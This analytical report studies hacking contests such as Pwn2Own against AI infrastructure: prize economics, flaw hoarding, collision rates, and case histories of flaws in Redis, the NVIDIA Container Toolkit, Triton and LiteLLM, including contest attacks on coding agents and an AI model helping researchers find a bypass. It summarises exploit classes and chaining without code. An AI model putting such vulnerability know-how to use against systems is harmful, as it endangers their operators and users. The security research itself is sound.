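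A weekly rate is also misleading if the researcher can't fill the remaining weeks with work that pays as well. At its Ireland contest, ZDI limited each contestant to five entries. On the original assumptions, five AI entries would earn about $86,700 in ten weeks. That is less than the server entry's $92,500, but it leaves ten weeks for other work.

Five smaller entries against AI products spread the risk better than the server entry, which has an even chance of earning nothing after five months of work. A salaried research team can survive that loss more easily than someone working alone. But an attack on Exchange brings far more points and probably more fame, which a security company may value above the prize.

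### What economists have worked out about prizes and flaws

Moldovanu and Sela (2001) asked in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* how an organiser with a fixed purse should divide it to draw out the most effort. In their model, contestants differ in ability, each knows only their own, and all expend their effort whether or not they win. The largest prize goes to whoever puts in the most effort. If each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last, or easier, the organiser should put the whole purse into one first prize. A second prize encourages middling contestants, but it also narrows the gap between first and second prize, so the strongest contestants reduce their effort by more than the others increase theirs. If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, several prizes can be better.

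The model's apparent case against paying for later successes applies poorly to Pwn2Own, because ZDI orders working exploits by lot rather than by the effort behind them. The best-prepared team can easily go third, so a payment for later successes works mostly as insurance against a bad draw. In the example above, paying only the first success would cut the AI entry's value from $17,300 to $8,300, and some researchers would not start.

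ZDI's purse is not fixed either, since it pays more when more entries succeed. The organiser also wants more than effort, because ten teams that find the same flaw do ten times the work for one repair. Contestants in the model have no other options, but a researcher can switch to another target, a standing bounty or a private buyer.

In *How to Buy Better Testing*, Schechter (2002) proposed that a software maker offer a reward for a new flaw and keep raising it until somebody reports one. Customers can then use the reward to judge the product. If nobody claims $50,000, finding a new flaw presumably costs more than that. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) identified this scheme as a kind of auction and analyzed it with auction theory. A tester who delays reporting a flaw may get a higher reward, but may also lose it to a rival who reports first.

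Pwn2Own doesn't keep raising a prize until somebody claims it, so an unclaimed prize is harder to interpret. Nobody attacked Dynamo on stage in Berlin for its $40,000 prize, but flex0geek had found flaws in it and registered, then withdrew the entry on 2 May after ZDI ruled that flaws of that kind were out of scope. Schechter's logic would therefore be wrong to imply that a flaw in Dynamo cost more than $40,000 to find. Nobody attacked Hyper-V for $250,000 either, which may mean that it is very hard to break, or that anyone able to break it had a better offer.

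In *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Böhme (2006) compared several of these schemes, including fixed rewards for breaking a product, auctions, brokers who buy flaws, insurance, and contracts whose value depends on whether someone finds a flaw by a given date. He asked, among other things, whether each scheme rewards finders and whether its prices show the public how secure a product is. Pwn2Own combines a fixed reward with a broker. It rewards finders well, but its prices are a poor guide to security because ZDI sets them and a sponsor can raise them even when the software hasn't changed.

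Schechter's and Ozment's schemes also have an advantage over a contest because they run continuously. A tester who has found a flaw can be paid on any day, while Pwn2Own pays on only a few days each year.

### Crowding, and stopping at one attack

If researchers choose targets by prize money per week of work, they will gather on new products that are easy to exploit until competition lowers their return to what they could earn elsewhere. ZDI slows this adjustment by paying for later successes. If only the first success earned money, each additional entrant would sharply cut everyone's expected payment. Under the Berlin rules, even a fifth clean success earns a quarter of the prize. Collisions discourage latecomers more than the smaller payments do, because the chance of a collision grows as more people search the same code.

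Five contestants registered to attack Codex in Berlin and one to attack Exchange, as this reasoning predicts, but money may not be the reason. LiteLLM and Dynamo appealed to flex0geek because both are written largely in Python and controlled over the web, which suited how flex0geek works. FuzzingLabs chose Ollama in 2025 partly because it already knew the code and could easily run the program on its own machines. Familiarity is also part of the calculation because it reduces the weeks of work, but a researcher with such skills might have chosen the same product without a prize.

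The rules also give a contestant little reason to keep looking once one attack works, because a second attack on the same product can't win anything. A standing bounty, in contrast, pays for each separate flaw. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reported that teams had found many exploits for Megatron Bridge "even if only one was needed to win". The rules did not oblige those teams to hand over the rest. They could have reported the spare flaws to NVIDIA, sold them to ZDI or saved them for another contest, and it is not public which they did.

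One reason to keep looking for vulnerabilities after finding a working attack is that the attack may stop working before the contest. After losing the LiteLLM attack, flex0geek offered ZDI a related flaw as a replacement and advised future contestants to prepare backups. A backup is less useful when a collision is discovered only after the demonstration, because the contestant has already used the entry.

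The risk of a collision also rises with the number of flaws in an attack. If each flaw has an independent 0.1 chance of already being known, an attack that uses five has a 0.41 chance of at least one collision. Even if none of its flaws collide, it earns no more than an attack that uses one. Contestants should therefore prefer attacks that use few flaws, and a vendor that wants to hear about minor weaknesses will learn more from a bounty that pays for each one.

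### Holding flaws back

A flaw reported to the vendor before the contest no longer counts as new. A researcher who finds a flaw in March must therefore choose between reporting it at once and keeping it until the contest in May.

Holding a flaw for the contest pays better than reporting it immediately when *s* × *V* is greater than *B*, where *B* is what an immediate report would earn, *V* is the expected payoff at the contest, and *s* is the chance that the flaw is still unpatched and unreported by then. In the example, *V* is $17,300. If *B* is $1,500, the most that huntr paid for a flaw in an open-source project, holding pays better if the flaw has at least a 9% chance of surviving. Over eight weeks, reporting would be the better choice only if the risk of losing the flaw exceeded about 26% a week. If an immediate report earned $10,000, a weekly risk of about 7% would be enough.

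This leaves out the work of turning a flaw into a reliable exploit, which a bounty often doesn't require. It also treats a lost flaw as worthless, though ZDI sometimes pays for a known flaw that the vendor hasn't yet patched. Still, contests pay so much more than bounties for flaws in open-source AI software that some researchers will probably wait for a contest. The gap widened in June 2026, when Huntr stopped accepting new open-source reports, leaving some projects with no bounty.

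flex0geek's case shows both the temptation and the danger of saving an exploit for a contest. flex0geek had the LiteLLM attack working on 25 March and submitted it to ZDI on 1 April for the contest in mid-May. On 20 April an independent researcher published an advisory on the last of the three flaws it used. Around the same time, BerriAI fixed the other two, apparently without public notice. The attack still worked on the version flex0geek was testing for the contest, but by then it relied on flaws that BerriAI knew about. flex0geek eventually had to abandon the attempt for a separate reason, the lack of a visa.

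Between October 2024 and February 2025, FuzzingLabs found seven flaws in Ollama and submitted them through huntr, where several reports went unexamined for months. When ZDI published its 2025 target list, the company began a full audit of Ollama. Four weeks before the contest, it found a memory error that could probably have let an attacker take over the server through a malicious model file, and it began building an exploit. Two weeks later, Ollama's developers removed the error in a large code rewrite. A Firefox patch also voided entries for the 2026 Berlin contest.

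Vendors can increase this risk on purpose. They can see from the target list where researchers are looking, then audit the same products and find flaws that contestants might be saving. According to Ventuzelo, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to audit Triton and the Container Toolkit before the 2025 contest, and they found more than 20 flaws.

While a researcher holds a flaw for a contest, users go on running software with a problem that someone could have reported. In 2026 ZDI published the target list nine weeks before the Berlin contest and eleven weeks before the Irish one, so a researcher who starts work at the announcement can hold a flaw for roughly that long at most. A researcher who expects a product to return as a target can wait longer. The two contests were nearly five months apart, and seven AI products were targets at both. The vendor's 90 days to produce a patch begin only after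 the contest.

How much harm this delay does depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. If nobody would have looked without the prize, users lose nothing by the wait, and a flaw reported in May is better than one never found. If the researcher would have found and reported it in March anyway, the contest has only delayed the repair. The LiteLLM case suggests that the contest only delayed the repair of at least one flaw, because somebody else disclosed it within 26 days of flex0geek's working exploit. In software that many people are examining, an attacker might find a flaw just as quickly.

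ZDI's entry rules for Ireland, by contrast, slightly discouraged researchers from saving every flaw for the contest. Contestants needed to have earned a total of at least $15,000 from ZDI, except for up to ten newcomers whom ZDI could admit at its discretion. Newcomers therefore had a reason to sell flaws through ZDI's ordinary programme first.

The risk of losing a flaw to an update should also steer contestants away from software that changes quickly. Trend Micro called Ollama a less than ideal target because a contestant can spend weeks on an exploit that fails on the latest version. Only one team attacked it in Berlin in 2026, despite the $40,000 prize. But new code also tends to contain more flaws, and FuzzingLabs gave Triton's "new & fast-moving codebase" as a reason for choosing it. The best contest target may therefore be a product that developers wrote in a hurry and have since left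 alone. The risk of losing a flaw is much smaller with a standing bounty, because researchers can report it the day they find it.

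## Contest results for AI infrastructure, 2025 to 2026

Contest results show which products researchers attacked and how often someone else already knew about the flaw. After each day of Pwn2Own, Childs posts each entry's contestant, target, outcome and payment. The table below totals the entries for AI products.

A full win means that every flaw in the attack was new. The collision column covers attacks in which some or all of the flaws were already known. The Ireland counts come from the schedule and from press reports, which include the notable successes but not every outcome. Those counts are therefore minimums, and a question mark marks a result missing from the press reports.

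| Event | AI target | Entries | Full wins | Collisions | Failures | Withdrawals | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own Berlin, May 2025 | NVIDIA Triton | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | $90,000 |
| | Redis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40,000 |
| | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30,000 |
| | Chroma | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| | pgvector, Ollama | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| | All AI targets | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | $180,000 |
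| zeroday.cloud, December 2025 | vLLM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| | Ollama | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, May 2026 | OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $90,000 |
| | Claude Code | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | $70,000 |
| | NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $42,500 |
| | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $75,000 |
| | LiteLLM | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $65,750 |
| | LM Studio | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $60,000 |
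| | Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| | Ollama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $28,000 |
| | Chroma | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| | Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| | pgvector, llama.cpp, NVIDIA Dynamo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| | All AI targets | 27 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 1 | $496,250 |
| Pwn2Own Ireland, October 2026 | Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 2 or more | 1 or more | ? | ? | ? | Over $40,000 |
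| | LiteLLM | 2 or more | 1 or more | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| | OpenAI Codex | 1 or more | 1 or more | ? | ? | ? | $40,000 or more |
| | Chroma | 1 or more | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| | NVIDIA Dynamo | 1 or more | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### 2025: seven attacks on Triton

Childs (2025) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* that contestants earned $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days, seven of them in AI products, at the first contest with an AI category. Of those seven, Wiz's research team used one against Redis and one against the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and Qrious Secure chained four against Triton. That leaves one for the attack on Chroma by Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team, the first win in the category. AI products accounted for a quarter of the zero-days and about 17% of the prize money.

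Seven of the ten AI entries targeted Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. On the first day, Childs recorded working attacks by Kheirkhah and by Viettel Cyber Security, and a failed attempt by Wiz. FuzzingLabs and Qrious Secure succeeded on day two. On day three, FPT NightWolf succeeded and STAR Labs ran out of time. Five teams could therefore run their own code on the server, but in four cases NVIDIA already knew about the flaw and had not yet patched it, and only Qrious Secure reported something new to the company.

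NVIDIA's audit before the contest is one likely source of its knowledge of the flaws, though earlier reports from outsiders could also explain it. If the audit was the source, the contest may still have led to the discovery of those flaws, but by NVIDIA's staff rather than the contestants. Childs did not say whether the four teams had used the same flaw or four different ones.

At zeroday.cloud that December, contestants attacked vLLM and Ollama on stage and ran out of time on both. Wiz paid out $320,000 of its $4.5 million pool, none of it for AI products. Most of the money went to attacks on databases, and $40,000 went to a container escape through the Linux kernel. Redis, one of those databases, was classed as an AI target at Pwn2Own that year, so the absence of AI wins depends partly on how each contest categorizes its targets.

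### Berlin 2026: most of the entries, a third of the money

In May 2026, ZDI paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, according to Childs. His posts for the three days list 49 entries, 27 of them against AI products. Those 27 earned $496,250, or 38% of the money. The $496,250 could be up to $10,000 too low, because the payments listed for the third day add up to $10,000 less than the total he announced.

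Childs's posts imply that 26 of the 47 flaws were in AI products, though he did not give that figure himself. The posts list the number of flaws in every successful attack outside the AI categories, and these total 21 after excluding one that was already known. In 2025, contestants showed 21 new flaws in browsers, operating systems, servers and other non-AI products, and seven in AI products, so the whole increase came from AI products.

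Most of that growth came from a longer list of targets. ZDI went from six AI targets to 13, while the average number of entries per target rose only from 1.7 to 2.1. ZDI also paid less for new flaws in AI products, about $19,000 each, than for those in other products, about $38,000 each.

Contestants won $205,000 from 11 entries against the coding agents, $153,750 from seven against local inference products, $117,500 from seven against NVIDIA's products, and $20,000 from two against the databases. Trend Micro called the NVIDIA and inference categories the most lucrative, which may be true of the prizes offered, but the coding agent category paid out more than either.

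Codex was the most popular AI target, with five entries. Compass Security, Summoning Team and Ikotas Labs each broke it with new flaws. Doyensec used a flaw OpenAI already knew about, and Viettel's attack failed. All four attacks on Claude Code worked, but all were collisions. Childs listed one of them as an attack on "Claude Desktop", which was not on the target list, but Trend Micro counted four teams as attacking Claude Code.

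Three contestants won cleanly on Megatron Bridge, and the fourth, STARLabs, had a collision. On LiteLLM, k3vg3n won cleanly with three flaws on the first day. Ikotas Labs then used flaws that were already known, and Out Of Bounds used a chain of flaws, one of which was already known.

The 27 AI entries came from 15 teams or individuals, and six of them accounted for 18 entries. Out Of Bounds attacked five AI products, earned all its prize money from them, and placed third in the whole contest. It was also the only team to attack Chroma or Ollama, so without it contestants would have attempted eight of the 13 AI targets instead of ten. The entry counts therefore reflect the preferences and skills of a small group of people, and one team's absence could change a product's apparent rank.

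### Ireland 2026: the same products again

The Irish contest in October paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days, and AI products probably accounted for a much smaller share than in Berlin. Attacks on one phone, Google's Pixel 10, earned about $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*), which is 44% of the total.

Contestants registered for at least five of the seven AI products. On the first day, Taisic Yun of Xint took control of LiteLLM with two flaws, and a team from VinSOC chained five zero-days to break Oracle's AI database, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*. Ikotas Labs broke Codex with one flaw, an argument injection, in which the attacker's text becomes extra options on a command the program runs. The attacks on Codex and the Oracle database each earned the full $40,000, according to Antipov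 (2026) in *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*. The schedule Childs published also listed attempts by Out Of Bounds on LiteLLM and Dynamo, and by VinSOC on Chroma.

Ikotas Labs also broke the Oracle database, as Antipov (2026) noted in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*. The payments suggest that this second attack was at least partly a collision. The team earned $361,000, including $300,000 for the Pixel 10 and $40,000 for Codex. Its attack on a printer failed, so the remaining $21,000 was for the database and a Samsung phone. If ZDI had paid half the prize for a second clean win, as it did in Berlin, the database would have earned $20,000, leaving only $1,000 for the phone.

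Contestants successfully exploited both Codex and LiteLLM in May and again in October. The May contestants had evidently not found every flaw that a skilled team could, though OpenAI and BerriAI may have introduced some of the October flaws in code they wrote over the summer.

### Whether entries follow the prize

Among the AI targets in Berlin in 2026, larger prizes did not go with more entries.

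| Full prize | AI targets | Entries | Entries per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Megatron Bridge (4), Chroma (1) | 5 | 2.5 |
| $30,000 | Cursor (2), pgvector (0) | 2 | 1.0 |
| $40,000 | Codex (5), Claude Code (4), LiteLLM (3), LM Studio (3), Ollama (1), Oracle's AI database (1), llama.cpp (0), Dynamo (0) | 17 | 2.1 |
| $50,000 | Container Toolkit (3) | 3 | 3.0 |

The correlation between prize size and number of entries across the 13 targets is 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few targets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong correlation in either direction is possible. The prizes also varied too little for a good test, since eight of the 13 were the same.

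Prizes vary much more across the whole contest, and there larger prizes seem to go with fewer entries. Exchange, Hyper-V, ESXi, SharePoint and the Chrome and Edge browsers carried prizes of $100,000 to $250,000 and drew six entries between them. Red Hat's version of Linux drew six by itself, for a first prize of $20,000. But ZDI offers more for products that are harder to break, so comparing products doesn't separate the effect of the prize from the effect of the difficulty.

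Following one product whose prize changed is a better test of whether larger prizes attract more entries. The prize for the Container Toolkit rose from $30,000 in 2025 to $50,000 in 2026, and the number of teams attacking it rose from one to three. Chroma's prize stayed at $20,000, and it drew one entry each year. This is what one would expect if larger prizes attract more entries, but two products are a very small sample. Part of the toolkit's increase also came only after March, so some contestants may have started work when the prize was smaller.

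At the Irish contest, ZDI offered up to $300,000 for a remote attack on either the Pixel 10 or the iPhone 17. Three teams attacked the Pixel on the last day alone, but Antipov reports that nobody registered for the iPhone. A large prize evidently isn't enough to attract entrants when researchers think the attack is too difficult or can sell it for more elsewhere.

### Novelty and ease

Nine of the 13 AI products in Berlin in 2026 were new to the contest. They drew 22 entries, or 2.4 each, compared with five entries, or 1.3 each, for the four products that returned from 2025. Novelty seems to attract entries, but half of the 22 targeted coding agents, which differ from the other products in more ways than being new. Excluding coding agents, the new products averaged 1.8 entries.

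Combined entries for the returning products, Chroma, pgvector, Ollama and the Container Toolkit, rose from two in 2025 to five in 2026. That number should have fallen if researchers mainly wanted code that nobody had attacked in a contest before.

How easy a target was to exploit fits the number of entries better than its prize or novelty does. Megatron Bridge and Chroma had the same $20,000 prize, the lowest in the AI categories. Four teams attacked Megatron Bridge, and each of the three clean wins took a single flaw. Only one team attacked Chroma, which Trend Micro described as generally well hardened, and that team needed two flaws. Codex had the most entries and was also exploited through single flaws. Trend Micro wrote that these flaws were similar and that the general idea behind them was already known, so a new contestant knew roughly where to look. Oracle's database had only one entry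 in Berlin, which failed, and the first team to exploit it in Ireland needed five flaws.

Childs gives the number of flaws used in 11 of the 14 clean AI wins in Berlin, and eight of those used only one. By contrast, the attack on Edge used four and the attack on Exchange used three.

Counting the flaws used in an attack is a circular way to measure ease, because the count exists only for products that somebody broke, so llama.cpp and pgvector cannot be scored. The measure is also unreliable, since STARLabs used five flaws to break LM Studio and OtterSec used one. Ease is also hard to separate from familiarity, because many security researchers use coding agents every day and few run Oracle's database.

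The organiser's choices also affect the counts. Trend Micro says ZDI received a record number of submissions for Berlin in 2026 and had to be selective about whom it admitted. For Ireland, it capped the number of contestants at 80, in addition to the earnings requirement. If ZDI turned away several attacks on one product to make room for others, the entries would be spread more evenly than researchers' interest was. Selection could also have had the opposite effect, but this cannot be checked because ZDI has not published the submissions it refused.

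### How often researchers find the same flaws

At the 2026 Berlin contest, 23 attacks on AI products worked on stage, and nine of them (39%) were full or partial collisions. Outside AI, 13 attacks worked and one was a partial collision. If the ten collisions had been distributed at random among the 36 working attacks, there would have been about a 5% chance of finding one or none among the 13 outside AI. The difference is probably real, although the calculation is less exact than it looks because some teams entered several products.

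Across the two Berlin contests, 13 of 31 working AI attacks were collisions, and eight of those 13 were on Triton or Claude Code. Among all other AI products, five of 22 working attacks (23%) were collisions.

A collision occurs when a contestant uses a flaw that was already known. The vendor may have found it, an outsider may have reported it, or an earlier contestant may have just shown it. In each Triton collision, the vendor already knew about the flaw. Trend Micro attributed two of the four Claude Code collisions to "the luck of the draw", because other contestants had already used those flaws at the same event.

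The labels are sometimes unclear. Childs wrote that the Ollama entry collided with a previous attempt, but no earlier contestant had attacked Ollama that week. Trend Micro wrote only that the flaw was known and unpatched. The entry could have matched an attack on a product that shares code with Ollama, or "previous attempt" could be a mistake.

How often contestants collide gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a product has. Suppose it has *N* flaws, all equally easy to find, and each of *k* contestants brings one at random. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of contestants, and each pair matches with probability 1/*N*, so the expected number of matches is *k*(*k* − 1)/(2*N*). Megatron Bridge had one collision and four contestants, who form six pairs. If that collision was with another contestant, the best simple guess is that *N* is about six.

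The guess of six flaws is very rough. With 20 equally findable flaws, at least two of four contestants would still find the same one about 27% of the time, and with 100 flaws, about 6% of the time. Some flaws are also easier to find than others, and contestants tend to find those first. Six is therefore closer to the number of easily found flaws than to the total in the program. Trend Micro's remark that the teams had found many exploits for Megatron Bridge also suggests that the total is higher.

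The real overlap is probably higher than the collision rate. A flaw that a vendor patches before the contest normally leads to a withdrawal or no registration, and never appears as a collision. This happened to two of the flaws in flex0geek's attack on LiteLLM. A team with several flaws can also choose a less obvious one that rivals are less likely to have. A clean win shows only that nobody had reported the flaw by that day, so somebody else might have found it a month later.

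A flaw that the vendor already knows about would probably have been fixed without the contest, even if the public demonstration speeds up the patch. If so, roughly four in ten working attacks on AI products added less to vendors' knowledge than the headlines suggest. The exact share is uncertain because partial collisions also include new flaws, and because two contestants who bring the same flaw to an event may both have looked for it only because of the prize.

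### Failures and products without entries

Contestants tried 26 attacks on AI products on stage in Berlin in 2026, and 23 of them (88%) worked. This rate doesn't measure how often researchers who set out to break an AI product succeed, because people register once they have an attack that works or nearly works. Those who found nothing, or whose attack stopped working after an update, don't appear in the results. Without a count of them, a high success rate could mean that the software is weak or that only well-prepared people entered.

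A failed attempt on stage is also weak evidence that a product is secure. One contestant failed to get an exploit for Oracle's AI database working in time in May, but at least two teams broke the database in October. Wiz failed against Triton in 2025 on the same day that two other teams succeeded.

Nobody attacked pgvector, llama.cpp or Dynamo in Berlin in 2026. However, flex0geek's withdrawn entry showed that Dynamo had flaws, and by October a team had registered to attack it for the same $40,000 prize. Ollama had no entries in 2025, although FuzzingLabs nearly entered, and Out Of Bounds broke into it in 2026.

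There is no such background for pgvector and llama.cpp. Their lack of entries could mean that the software is well written, that researchers find it dull, or that the people able to attack it preferred to target Codex. A team that found a flaw in the code llama.cpp shares with Ollama may also have used it against Ollama instead.

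## What happened to individual contest vulnerabilities

The published results stop at the end of each contestant's attempt. For a few flaws, the finders, the vendors and ZDI have since released enough information to trace them from the first search to the patch. These histories can show that a contest can prompt a search or a repair, but not how often this happens, because people mostly write up their most dramatic finds and rarely describe weeks spent finding nothing.

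### Redis: a memory error about 13 years old

Wiz's research team broke into Redis, the in-memory data store, at the Berlin contest on 16 May 2025. The flaw, CVE-2025-49844, was a use-after-free, meaning the program kept using memory after freeing it. An attacker who controls what that memory holds next can often take over the program. Redis lets users run scripts in a sandbox, and the flaw let a malicious script escape and run code on the host machine.

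According to Wiz's *RediShell*, the error had been in the source code for about 13 years and affected every version. Wiz counted roughly 330,000 Redis instances reachable from the internet, about 60,000 of which had no authentication. Most of these instances are not AI systems.

Wiz described the attacker as already logged in. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), however, states that the attack requires no authentication. Both can be right, because the official Redis container does not require a password by default. The 60,000 open instances were therefore in the most danger.

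Redis released a patch on 3 October, 140 days after the demonstration, and Wiz and ZDI published their accounts three days later. The developers of Valkey, a separate project that began as a copy of Redis's code, patched the flaw on the same day as Redis. The flaw also affected the managed Redis services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell, so one contest entry led to repairs in products other than the one listed in the contest.

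Of the flaws covered here, the one in Redis is the most likely to have stayed hidden without a prize. The code was public for 13 years, and apparently nobody reported the error. Wiz then demonstrated it within three months of ZDI adding Redis to the target list. But Wiz did not explain in its account why it examined Redis, and its researchers look for flaws in cloud software for a living. They might have found the flaw a year later without the prize, or found it earlier and saved it for the contest.

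Wiz also cited the cloud's dependence on software such as Redis as a motive for starting zeroday.cloud.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit: a search already under way

The next day, 17 May, the same team escaped from a container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a highly privileged helper process on the host. That process accepted environment variables (settings that programs read as they start) from the container without restricting them. A hostile container could use this to take control of the host. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-23266.

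Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* does not state when the error was introduced. Releases before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one optional mode, while versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 were vulnerable more generally, so most of the exposure may have come from a fairly recent change, unlike the old error in Redis.

Nobody can count the affected machines by searching the internet, because the attack arrives inside a container image and the host doesn't have to be online. In the talk on the first AI category, Ventuzelo said the toolkit was present in about 37% of environments. The danger was greatest on shared cloud machines. Wiz had already shown that similar escapes exposed customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

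NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, 59 days after the demonstration, and Wiz published details on 17 July. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of 18 July. That was three days after the bulletin, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did later.

The contest probably did not prompt Wiz to look for this flaw. Wiz described the finding as part of its continuing research into the software that AI services run on, and it had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit in 2024, before Pwn2Own had an AI category. The contest may have affected when Wiz finished the work and where it submitted the flaw.

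Still, the entry was a full win, so it gave NVIDIA something the company's own audit before the contest had missed. In May 2026, an IBM researcher known as chompie and a team called PWN2DACA each broke the toolkit again.

### Triton: a known flaw that stayed open

FuzzingLabs attacked Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, on 16 May 2025 with a command injection. In this kind of attack, a program includes text from an outsider in a system command, and the system runs that text as instructions. This flaw let an attacker run code on the server over the network. NVIDIA already knew about it, so the entry was one of the four Triton collisions.

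In September, NVIDIA released a fix for the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-23316 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw stayed open for at least 15 weeks after the contest, even though NVIDIA had known about it beforehand.

In this case, the contest did prompt a search for vulnerabilities. FuzzingLabs had spent the previous winter on Ollama and picked Triton while comparing the products on ZDI's list. It also found more flaws than it could enter. One leaked memory addresses, which helps an attacker build a larger exploit, and others let malformed requests crash the server.

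The contest's target list also seems to have prompted NVIDIA's audit, since Ventuzelo said the company assigned the engineers after seeing its products there. His account is secondhand, because he is a contestant describing another company's internal work. NVIDIA later published 17 CVEs in August and five more in September, some presumably from the audit and some from contestants. For example, the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) credits the contest for the discovery of a flaw that let a request write past the end of a block of memory. An attacker needs to combine it with other flaws, so it was probably one of the four that Qrious Secure chained together.

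Ordinary bounties can be slow too. In December 2024, FuzzingLabs sent huntr a report describing a way to trick Ollama into disclosing access tokens. It was one of the FuzzingLabs reports on Ollama that huntr left unexamined. Another company later received the CVE after its automated tool reproduced the same attack. The credit on a CVE record therefore doesn't reliably show who found the flaw first or why they were looking for it.

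### LiteLLM: four attacks in two months

STAR Labs, a security company that regularly competes at Pwn2Own, began studying the LiteLLM gateway after seeing it on the target list for the contest's 2026 Berlin event. The company's *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes how LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, kept fixing the flaws that the team planned to use. Most of the attacks combined small errors in separate parts of the gateway, such as its logins, its handling of secrets and its connections to outside tools.

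| LiteLLM version | Released in 2026 | Main classes of flaw | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.3 | 17 March | Login bypass, then template injection or a sandbox escape | A patch, a public advisory and a ruling by ZDI |
| 1.83.7 | 19 April | Missing permission checks that let a user become an administrator | A patch |
| 1.83.10 | 28 April | Missing permission checks on invitations to new users | A patch |
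| 1.83.14 | 2 May | Leak of the master key, which controls the whole gateway | A patch, though the contest version lacked it |

STAR Labs found the first set with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic. The login bypass required a way to overload LiteLLM's database, and the model found one within minutes of being asked. But the bypass also depended on an optional setting, and ZDI ruled that the contest machine would not use that setting. ZDI would instead give contestants an ordinary user's key, so STAR Labs had to turn that user into an administrator.

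STAR Labs found some later flaws by reading BerriAI's fixes for earlier ones. BerriAI had added a check on who could grant a key extra permissions, but the check missed a second place where a user could set the same permissions. In April, BerriAI had also blocked a leak nearly identical to the master-key leak in one part of the program, but left another part open. A contest that brings in more reports can therefore lead to patches that show researchers and attackers where to look next.

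STAR Labs never entered its LiteLLM attack in the contest. Shortly before the event, it learned that BerriAI had fixed the master-key leak and that submission limits had kept ZDI from registering its entry. Afterwards, the team discovered that the contest had used a version released on 8 May without that fix. It adapted its attack to that version and got it to work. A fix can therefore exist in a project's code while the version that people install still has the flaw.

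The contest clearly caused STAR Labs's search, and flex0geek also chose LiteLLM from the list. It is less clear that their work led to many additional repairs, because other people kept finding the same flaws:

- The advisory that made part of flex0geek's attack public, CVE-2026-42203, described a template injection, in which the program executes instructions hidden in a text template. STAR Labs's first attack used the same flaw.
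- Both contestants also found that users could promote themselves to administrator. BerriAI fixed this in version 1.83.10, according to advisory texts that DepScope collected.
- The sandbox escape in STAR Labs's first attack became public on 9 April, when X41 D-Sec (2026), a German security company, published it with no confirmed patch. The fix came about three weeks later.

flex0geek reported the self-promotion flaw and a related one to BerriAI after the company had quietly fixed them. If that report led to the advisory, the contest added an entry to the public record without adding a repair.

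LiteLLM's developers also had a reason to improve security apart from Pwn2Own, because attackers had planted malicious code in two LiteLLM releases in March. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run the company, wrote that it hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway after that incident, and they announced a bug bounty. STAR Labs attributed the fast patches to several things, including a new release system built after the attack, reports from other researchers and perhaps a push to harden the product before Pwn2Own. ZDI published its target list also in March, so the dates don't help separate the contest's effect from the attack's.

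In April, attackers began exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, a SQL injection that needed no login, within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* warned that attackers could chain LiteLLM's newly disclosed flaws, including the template injection, to run code. There is no evidence that attackers used the template injection before the patch, but if flex0geek had reported it earlier, that could have removed one flaw from the chain.

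Researchers continued to find flaws in LiteLLM after the contest. The Hacker News (2026) described another chain in June, found by the security company Obsidian and fixed in version 1.83.14. Later, the security firm Trail of Bits examined the code under a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM announced several weeks of further fixes and advisories. By October, when a contestant in Ireland exploited two more flaws in LiteLLM, paid auditors, bounty hunters and contestants had all examined the same code, so it would be hard to credit the next CVE to any one of these groups.

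### SharePoint: from the contest to an attack

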